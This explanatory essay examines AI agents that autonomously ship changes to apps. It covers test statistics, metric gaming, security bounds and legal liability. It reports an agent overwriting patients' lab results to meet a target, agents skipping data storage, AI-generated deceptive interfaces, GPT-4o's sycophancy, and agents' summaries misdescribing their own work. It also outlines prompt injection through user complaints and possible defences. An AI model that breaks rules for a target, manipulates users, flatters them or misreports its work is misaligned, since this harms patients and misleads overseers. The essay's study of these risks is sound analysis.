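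Amplitude promises on its sales page, *Self-Improving Products*, that "Low-risk changes ship on their own" and sensitive ones wait for review, but it admits that only parts of this exist today. According to the June post, even simple fixes to Amplitude's own development tools needed a person's approval.

Smaller companies say they have gone further. A customer of Versey, which makes a writing app, complained on a call that the text on a button was too technical. In *Autonomous Product Development*, Taylor reports that one agent listened to the call and created a task, and another shipped the fix, although nobody on the product team had heard the complaint. Taylor calls the experiment "n=1" and reports that the agents spent $2,400 on the first night. Another company, Chipp, says that its agents once fixed an error 16 minutes after it appeared in the logs, and that they release 20 to 30 changes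 a day without human review.

Versey and Chipp each improve one product that all their customers share. A platform could run the same kind of loop separately for every clinic, and hosting companies are starting to promote the parts of such a loop. In *Software that ships itself*, Tadeusz describes apps on the hosting service Vercel that monitor themselves and ship their own experiments.

### Why let agents choose the changes

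According to Taylor, only a fraction of customers' problems reach the company, only a fraction of those become tasks, and most tasks never leave the backlog. Taylor estimates that even a small improvement used to cost about $500, including staff time, and that agents have cut this to about $100. The benefit could be larger for per-user software, because a change doesn't have to suit everyone. The ColorNote user who kept deleting notes by accident could get a confirmation window without asking, because the deletions and hurried attempts to undo them would show up in the usage data.

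A loop can also repair faults that nobody would otherwise repair. The clinic has no engineers, so without a loop its app's flaws may remain until someone exploits them. An agent that watches for errors can start a repair at any hour, and it can install a corrected library before attackers work out what the correction fixes. Conffab's *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Engineering* summarises a talk about a school platform that turns its error logs into tasks. Claude resolves roughly half of these tasks without a person writing code, though people review the fixes. Treybig, in *Autonomous product loops*, expects loops to handle errors more easily than product improvements, because an error clearly needs fixing, but people can disagree about what counts as an improvement.

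The third argument is that people are bad at predicting which changes will help. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives estimates of how often tested ideas improve a product: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. If professionals are wrong most of the time, a clinic manager who requests changes on instinct is unlikely to do better and, without measurement, will never find out which changes made things worse. A loop that measures every change and removes the failures would be a real improvement, provided it has enough users to measure.

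### How many users a measurement needs

Suppose 10% of patients who open the booking page finish a booking, and a change raises this to 11%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Kohavi and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of users in each group:

n = 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much the results vary between users. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance and 0.84 from the 80% power. For the clinic:

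n = 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² = 14,400

A slightly more exact calculation, which uses the variance of both groups, gives about 14,700 patients per group, or nearly 30,000 in all. If 100 new patients used the clinic's app each day, the test would take about 300 days. With 200 patients in each group, the clinic could reliably detect only a change large enough to double the rate from 10% to 20%.

When a loop tests changes on too few users, many of the improvements it finds will be false. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes, of which 100 really help. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the useful changes. About 22 of the 900 useless changes also look like improvements by chance, so 22% of the apparent improvements are false. If having too few users lowers the power to 20%, the tests detect only 20 useful changes. About 22 useless ones still pass, and they make up more than half of the apparent improvements.

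False winners can look convincing. In one published test, 3 of 82 visitors to the old version of a web page did what its owner wanted, compared with 12 of 75 for the new version, a 337% rise in the success rate. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a more plausible 10% rise. They put the chance that the result was false at 63%, even if a third of such ideas work.

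*In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) argues that false positives matter less in product tests than in drug trials, because keeping a new button that is no better than the old one does the company little harm. This is reasonable for one button, but an automated loop that keeps hundreds of useless changes also keeps their code, any of which can contain a flaw.

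An app builder can pool results by testing the same change at many clinics. At 100 patients each, 300 clinics would supply the 30,000 patients needed, if the platform randomly assigns individual patients within each clinic. If it assigns whole clinics, it needs more patients, because patients at one clinic resemble each other. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of just 0.01, the builder would need about 600 clinics.

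Pooling data across clinics works only for a change that makes sense in every clinic's program, which favours shared components over one-off code. It also estimates an average effect, so a reminder that helps most clinics may annoy the patients of this one.

**Repeated trials on one person.** Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a treatment works for a particular patient. In an N-of-1 trial, as *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* explains, one participant tries two or more treatments several times in random order. At the clinic, a receptionist could use two versions of the day's list on randomly chosen days while the app records the minutes spent correcting mistakes. If that time typically varies by about 10 minutes from day to day (its standard deviation), and the clinic wants to detect a saving of 10 minutes, the same formula gives:

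n = 16 × 10² ÷ 10² = 16 days with each version

That is a little over six working weeks. A saving of five minutes would take four times as long to detect. *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies* notes that such trials suit treatments that researchers can withdraw without a lasting effect, such as reminders in an exercise app. A new screen layout is less suitable because the receptionist gets used to it. The rest of the program also has to stay much the same for those six weeks, which a loop that releases changes every day would not allow.

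*N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* says that researchers can combine a series of these trials to estimate both the average effect and the effect on each person. This is probably the best statistical method available for per-user software, but it only works for frequent events, such as daily corrections. It won't reveal a privacy leak that happens once a year.

Treybig suggests that agents could run simulated experiments where real users are scarce. These experiments need few resources, but simulated patients behave as a model predicts, so the model gap also affects the results.

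### What usage figures leave out

An optimisation loop improves whatever its owner measures, and usage figures rarely reflect security. If the clinic's goal is more completed bookings, removing the sign-in step would count as an improvement. Patients would finish faster and completed bookings would rise, but anyone could book or cancel in another person's name. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects, so it dumps dirt on the floor to sweep it up again. In an earlier case, an agent made a database faster by not storing its users' data.

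Rare harms are hard to detect even when someone measures them. A test would need about 23,500 users in each group to detect that a change had doubled the share of users harmed from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

Giving the agent security rules as well as a goal helps, but agents sometimes break stated rules to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. One task was to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualified. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them.

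Violations ranged from none in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok-4.20, and most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Several did so often even when the instructions only mentioned the target without ordering them to reach it. The researchers deliberately left loopholes in some tasks, so these rates aren't estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Opus 4.7's result suggests that a better model can largely avoid the problem, but the clinic shouldn't have to rely on the model alone.

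Verheyden (2026), in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, adds that what a team considers good depends on opinions that keep changing, while an automatic loop keeps optimising for an outdated version. Verheyden writes about improving AI agents, but the point also applies to apps. Verheyden would automate most of the loop and still have people regularly read a sample of what users experienced. If people read only the cases that an agent has flagged, they will miss the kinds of problem that nobody told it to look for.

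### Interfaces that manipulate their users

A change can also raise a usage figure by working against the user. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models generate 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, deal banners and pages for cancelling a membership. Interaction designers then labelled the deceptive designs. When the instructions didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. When the instructions listed business goals, such as maximising sales and time on the site, the share rose to 68.3%. When they called for following principles of good usability, the share was 46.7%, but the difference from 52.5% could be due to chance.

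Some of the examples are plainly manipulative. One page for cancelling a membership offered only a button to pause it, and some shopping carts had no way to remove an item. The researchers also counted milder examples, such as bright button colours meant to create urgency. Many people would call those ordinary design, so the 52.5% depends on a broad definition. The models also date from 2025. The increase under business goals is more informative, because the same designers labelled all the parts by the same rules.

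This experiment did not measure whether the designs worked. An optimisation loop would measure that and keep the designs that did. If patients keep more of their appointments when they can't find the cancel button, the clinic's figures improve, and the loop would retain the design that hides it.

Defenders of the optimisation loop can point out that human designers used deceptive techniques first, and that shops have used false urgency for years. Better instructions may also reduce deception. When Chen and colleagues told two of the models to respect values such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent, 38.9% of a smaller set of parts were deceptive, compared with 54.2% without the instruction, although the differences between the prompts weren't statistically significant.

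Whether there is a motive to manipulate users depends on who sets the goal. Someone who has an agent improve a private to-do list has no reason to trick its only user. A vendor that makes a variant for each customer has a motive, and could learn which tricks work on which customers. The clinic falls between these cases because the manager chooses the goal but the result affects the patients.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

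Giving users' approval too much weight can make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so a loop that tests changes one at a time could miss a similar problem.

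*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in the A/B test preferred the updated model's answers and were more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users in the trial liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

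People made that decision, but an automated loop that released whichever version won the A/B test would have released the same one, with nobody to raise concerns. The case is also a reason to doubt that human approval will catch such problems, since the people involved had the warning and gave more weight to the figures.

OpenAI's rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. The company finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday loud public complaints had made the problem clear. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

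OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default can't suit 500 million people a week. Per-user software could give each person a different default, but if an automated loop fits each person's program to that person's own approval, the people who most enjoy flattery will get the most of it, and no other users will see the same version and complain.

### Reviews that go out of date

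Every change can invalidate earlier evidence about the program. Suppose agents make 25 changes a day, the middle of Chipp's range, and each adds 334 lines, as Amplitude's repair of the stop button did. That is 8,350 new lines a day, about as many as in the median application that Deng and colleagues collected, and a specialist would need 21 hours to read them.

Even a very low rate of mistakes adds up. If each change has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious vulnerability, the chance of at least one in a month of 750 changes is:

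1 − 0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 53%

A computer can repeat many checks after every change. The test with two patient accounts takes about 100 requests, and a proof checker can recheck a proof whenever the code changes. Leaving the program alone isn't safe either, because its libraries age and attackers improve. But a computer can't check whether doctors, receptionists and patients still agree with the access rules, and nobody will ask them 25 times a day. The platform could instead release each week's changes together, so that reviewers see only the net difference.

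### Users' messages as a way into the code

One Versey customer's complaint about a button led to a change in the code that every customer runs. That customer meant well, but changing code in response to feedback this way gives anyone who can send a message some influence over the program.

A patient at the clinic might write, "I can't tell which appointments are my husband's. Please show names in the calendar." An agent that grants this request too broadly will show everyone's names to everyone. An attacker could make the same request deliberately, or hide instructions to the agent in a complaint. Attackers could also use error logs and session recordings, since these contain text that users have typed.

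As with web pages, the platform can separate the agent that reads messages from the one that changes the app. The reading agent could pass on only a few fixed facts, such as which screen the complaint concerns and whether something is broken, confusing or missing. The coding agent would never see the user's words, which blocks hidden instructions but also loses the detail that made the Versey customer's complaint so easy to act on.

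Amplitude's system also looks for agreement between different signals, treating a single signal as "a guess" and three corroborating signals as "a decision". This protects against noise better than against an attacker. One person can send a complaint, click the same button repeatedly and abandon the page, which produces a message, a recording and a usage figure that all agree. One such person hardly matters in a product with a million users, but five fake accounts could look like a trend in the clinic's app. The platform can still accept suggestions from users' messages, but it should let only the owner decide who may see what.

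### Ways to bound the loop

| Bound | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted kinds of change | Any change to sign-in, access rules or stored data | A harmful change of a permitted kind, such as a misleading label |
| Fixed security conditions | Any change that breaks a rule someone has written and can check | Harm that no rule covers |
| Human approval by risk | Changes that a person recognises as dangerous | Risks that the person can't see or decides to accept |
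| Automatic reversal | Visible faults that would otherwise continue | Leaked data, and harm that raises the usage figures |

The clinic could let agents alter font sizes, wording and the order of buttons, but not the database or the list of outside services. Regulators already pre-approve some changes to medical devices in a similar way. The platform has to enforce the limit by controlling which files and settings the agent can change, because the agent may wrongly label a change "low-risk". Even wording changes need some care, because changing "reason for visit (optional)" to "reason for visit (required)" makes every patient disclose health information.

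**Fixed security conditions.** The platform can require every new version to pass the same security tests, which the agents can neither edit nor read. These conditions should be absolute, and not part of the score. If *u* is the gain in usage and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the conditions, the loop should choose the change *c* that does the following:

maximise *u*(*c*), provided that *s*₁(*c*), …, *s*ₖ(*c*) are all true

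If the platform instead subtracted two points from the score for each violation, a change that raised completed bookings by three points but exposed patients' records would still raise the score. Conditions can also limit manipulation, for instance by requiring that cancelling an appointment take no more steps than booking one.

Amplitude offers three levels of human control, from approving every change to staying out entirely. It would be sensible to match approval to risk, letting agents fix a broken link alone but having them stop and ask before the app collects new data or shows existing data to someone new. Osmani, a developer who runs many agents at once, thinks human judgement is moving to the start of the work, where people decide what they want, and to the end, where they weigh evidence and risk.

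A manager who approves a change based on the agent's summary may approve something the agent didn't build. *Design Theater* (2026) compared the explanations of five interface-building tools with the 120 interfaces they produced, and often found mismatches, mostly in how the interface was supposed to function. It would be safer for the platform to compare the old and new versions itself and report the difference in plain terms, such as "Receptionists will now see the reason for each visit."

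**Automatic reversal.** A program with few users produces too little data to confirm most improvements, but often enough to detect a serious breakage. If 98% of cancellations normally succeed and failures are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.02³, or eight in a million. The platform can therefore restore the previous version after three consecutive failures with little risk of a false alarm. The clinic could sensibly let agents repair errors and install security fixes under fixed conditions, while keeping automated attempts to increase bookings switched off.

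## Who is responsible for a program with one user

An agent made most of the security decisions in the clinic's app. If one of those decisions exposes patients' records, somebody has to tell the patients, repair the app and perhaps pay compensation. App builders' terms usually leave these responsibilities to the customer, who never saw the decisions, but the law sometimes divides them differently.

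### What app builders' terms require of users

Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since August, users are "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable provides the code "as is" and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except where the law forbids such a limit. If the clinic paid $25 a month, it could recover at most $300, about a seventh of what a specialist might charge to read a median-sized application.

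The terms also forbid customers from storing health information and other sensitive data unless their plan or a separate agreement allows it. Customers who do so anyway must cover any resulting claims against Lovable. If the clinic were on a standard plan, Lovable's agent would have put it in breach by adding the "reason for visit" box.

Under Replit's *Shared responsibility model*, the company secures its platform and warns users of problems it can see, such as libraries with known flaws. Users own the code the agent writes, should read it before publishing, and are solely responsible for access control and penetration testing (having someone attack the app to find its flaws). Replit's reason is that these tasks depend on "context only you have". The manager does have the context to decide that only doctors may see the reason for a visit, and Replit sensibly advises users to explain such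 rules to the agent. But the manager can't check that the server enforces them.

The same division appears when something goes wrong. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that researcher Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an educational app that Lovable had showcased. The app exposed more than 18,000 user records. Lovable responded that users should take more care.

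Stanford Law School points out that vendors used the same "as is" clauses when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. It suggests vendors could offer warranties based on test results instead, but notes that insurers have no category for pricing software that nobody has reviewed.

### Three European laws

A contract between the clinic and its app builder doesn't bind the patients, who never agreed to it. Three European Union laws matter most here. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to secure digital products before selling them and to repair flaws afterwards. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, alongside any claims they have under national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs anyone who handles personal data, with some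 exceptions.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report attacks and serious incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products new to the market |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |

The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December, corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It works through national laws, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes uneven progress in passing them.

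Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even for free. "Placing on the market" means supplying the product in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it can't be the manufacturer.

### A private app

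Suppose a runner has an agent write a training diary app and doesn't share it. The runner isn't putting a product on the market, so the Cyber Resilience Act imposes no duties on them. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities either. This changes if the runner sells the app, or gives it away and uses other people's data for advertising, because both can count as commercial activity. If the runner's club records its members' injuries in the app, the household exception probably no longer applies.

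It is less clear whether the app builder counts as the diary's manufacturer. Its agent wrote the program and the runner paid for the service, but the company markets only the builder under its own name, not the diary. The Product Liability Directive defines manufacturers more broadly, to include anyone who develops a product. If a fault in the diary's heart-rate limit injured the runner, a claim against the app builder would be easier to argue under the Directive, though no court has yet applied it.

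### A vendor's variant for one customer

The law is clearest when a vendor compiles a separate app for a customer to install, such as a version of a notes app with an added confirmation window. The vendor is the manufacturer, and having only one user doesn't exempt the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance from July, explains that variants with different components, settings or functions count as distinct products. The vendor may use one risk assessment for a family of products only if the differences between them don't affect security.

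A confirmation window would probably pass that test, and a new way to upload files would not. A vendor with a million customers would presumably have an agent sort the requests. If the agent sorted one incorrectly, the vendor would have released a product without assessing its risks.

The Act treats a product as new after a "substantial modification", a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Adding languages or improving the visual design usually doesn't count. Adding an input element that needs checks on what users enter can count, because it gives attackers more to attack. By that standard, an agent that adds features every day could create what the Act treats as a new product several times a week. The vendor needn't repeat tests on parts that a change doesn't affect, but it has to identify those parts first.

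Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. A vendor of shared software can often provide security updates for only the latest version if users can upgrade for free. But a customer with their own variant might lose the feature they asked for by moving to the shared version, so the vendor may have to repair each variant.

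If attackers exploit a flaw, the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's page on reporting under the *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that these rules already apply to products on sale before the Act. The vendor would have little time to find out how many other variants have the same flaw.

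Business customers can agree to change some terms for a "tailor-made" product, such as its default settings. OSADL (2026), an association for open-source software in industry, says the product must fit a particular purpose for a particular business user. Someone who wants a confirmation window in a private notes app therefore doesn't qualify. Minor customisation without specific contract terms doesn't qualify either, according to Sorena's *Tailor-made products*, which summarises the Commission's answers to common questions.

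None of this bans unreviewed code, but Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* concludes that truly vibe-coded software is unlikely to meet the requirements, partly because nobody has examined the libraries the agent chose. Kemper warns that an agent can also generate the risk assessment and technical documents, which would look plausible without describing what the vendor did.

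If the variant injures someone, the vendor is liable under the Directive regardless of fault, as Covington (2025) explains. The harm can be psychological, and can include property damage of any amount. Reed Smith adds that a missing security update can be a defect, and that a company can't exclude this liability by contract. Courts can also presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, so a vendor whose agents overwrite a variant every day should keep every version.

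### The clinic's own app

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the clinic's app if patients install it on their phones. The clinic would then probably be its manufacturer, because it had the app developed and offers it under its own name. The server behind the app would count as part of the product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the July guidance excludes web apps used only in a browser, unless they support another product.

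The distinction between browser and phone apps is a poor way to separate safe programs from dangerous ones. The server lacks the ownership check, so a stranger can cancel the same appointments whether patients use a browser or a phone app. Most per-user software from app builders runs in a browser, so the Act does not cover much of it. Larger hosting companies have security duties under a separate directive, NIS2, but those duties probably don't extend to the access rules in each customer's app.

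Under the GDPR, the clinic is the "controller" of its patients' data because it decides why and how to use the data. The app builder that hosts the data for the clinic is normally a "processor". The clinic may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract that sets out what the processor may do with the data. Both the clinic and the app builder must protect the data in proportion to the risk, and health data receives extra protection.

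Suppose a patient tells the clinic on Monday morning that the whole appointments table is open. The clinic normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, so its deadline is Thursday morning. If the risk to patients is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. The manager will probably need the platform's logs to find out whose records someone downloaded. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring clinics to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

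Patients can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss. The Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate people for a loss of privacy alone, so it wouldn't cover the leak by itself. It could apply if a stranger cancelled an appointment and the delay made a patient's illness worse. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it covers software that people use through a browser, and its definition of manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. The patient might therefore have a claim against the clinic, the app builder or both.

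A later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the Directive (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Adding referral letters in spring could be enough to bring the clinic's app from last winter under the new rules.

### The position in the United States

The US has no general law on the security of software products. Kemper describes a mixture of industry-specific rules, contracts and liability claims, and says companies often escape liability by limiting their warranties. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make false security claims. For a US clinic, the most important law is usually HIPAA, the health-privacy law, which requires an agreement with any company that handles patients' records on the clinic's behalf. A manager who accepts an app builder's standard terms has probably not signed such an agreement.

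### Approving a range of changes in advance

Most of these rules assume that a manufacturer finishes a product, assesses it and then changes it occasionally. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for medical devices that change more often. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

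1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether it will be the same on every device.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours too, may need a new application.

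The guidance allows plans under which devices differ between hospitals or even patients, so variety alone doesn't rule the method out. An app builder could write a similar plan for all its clinics. The plan might let an agent add a field to a form on its own, provided that only doctors can read the field until the manager decides otherwise and that the test with two patient accounts still passes. Under that plan, reception would not have been able to see the "reason for visit" box at first.

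The method works much less well for requests that nobody foresaw. A plan has to describe changes precisely enough to test them, but people use agents because they can ask for anything. A plan that allowed "any feature the clinic needs" would not specify any change to test. Combinations of changes would also need testing.

Nobody has the FDA's role for a booking app, because US law excludes appointment scheduling from the definition of a medical device. An independent auditor could approve the app builder's plan instead. European law leaves some room for this, since whether a new purpose counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the manufacturer foresaw it in the original risk assessment. But foreseeing a change doesn't excuse an increase in risk.

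### What app stores require

App stores also review a program before people can install it, and restrict how it can change afterwards. Apple's review guidelines forbid apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. They make exceptions for some teaching apps and for small web-based programs inside a larger app, whose developer is responsible for them. Google Play forbids apps from updating themselves except through Google Play, or downloading executable code from elsewhere. It exempts code that runs in an interpreter with limited access to the phone, such as JavaScript on a web page inside the app.

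A vendor that compiles a different phone app for each customer would therefore have to get each app reviewed or put the differences in web code. Apple also rejects apps from app-generation services unless the content provider submits them. The clinic would have to submit its app under its own name, which would strengthen the case for treating the clinic as the manufacturer.

These rules prevent an app from turning into something else after it passes review, but they do little to protect the clinic's patients. The store receives the part of the app that runs on the phone, while the ownership check belongs on the server. The agent can change the server the next day without approval from Apple or Google, and an app that runs in the browser doesn't go through the stores.

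### Platform, user or model developer

Platforms should arguably bear some duties because they can prevent the most harm for the least money. A platform chooses the defaults, hosts the database, and can add a security reminder to every request and run one test on every app. But it can't know every clinic's rules. If it had to pay for every wrong access rule, it might ban health apps, and a clinic manager might instead use an agent on an office laptop, with no shared protection.

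Users know what the program is for, choose whose data it holds and benefit from it. A clinic already has a duty to protect its paper records, and it would be odd if that duty disappeared when an agent wrote the filing system. However, a duty prevents harm only if the person responsible can carry it out. The clinic's manager can't find a missing ownership check by being more careful, and may not be able to afford a specialist. Kemper adds that customers generally can't judge the security of software, so they can't reward safer vendors.

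Because models repeat the same mistakes in many programs, a model developer could remove a common flaw from thousands of future apps by improving one model. No platform can fully compensate for a model that writes insecure code. But the developer doesn't know where the code will run or whether the app will hold recipes or medical records, and often doesn't control the harness or the request. If anyone can download the model, the developer also can't correct the copies already in use.

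Responsibility is best divided according to what each party can do. The platform should be responsible for rules that nearly every app needs, such as keeping one user's records from another. It should also have to show test results for each app, because an agent can write convincing paperwork for an insecure one. The clinic should be responsible for deciding who may see what, but only after the platform has asked in plain language. Model developers should publish how often their models write vulnerable code when nobody mentions security, so that platforms can choose between models. Lovable's and Replit's terms currently make the user responsible for both the access decisions and the technical checks.
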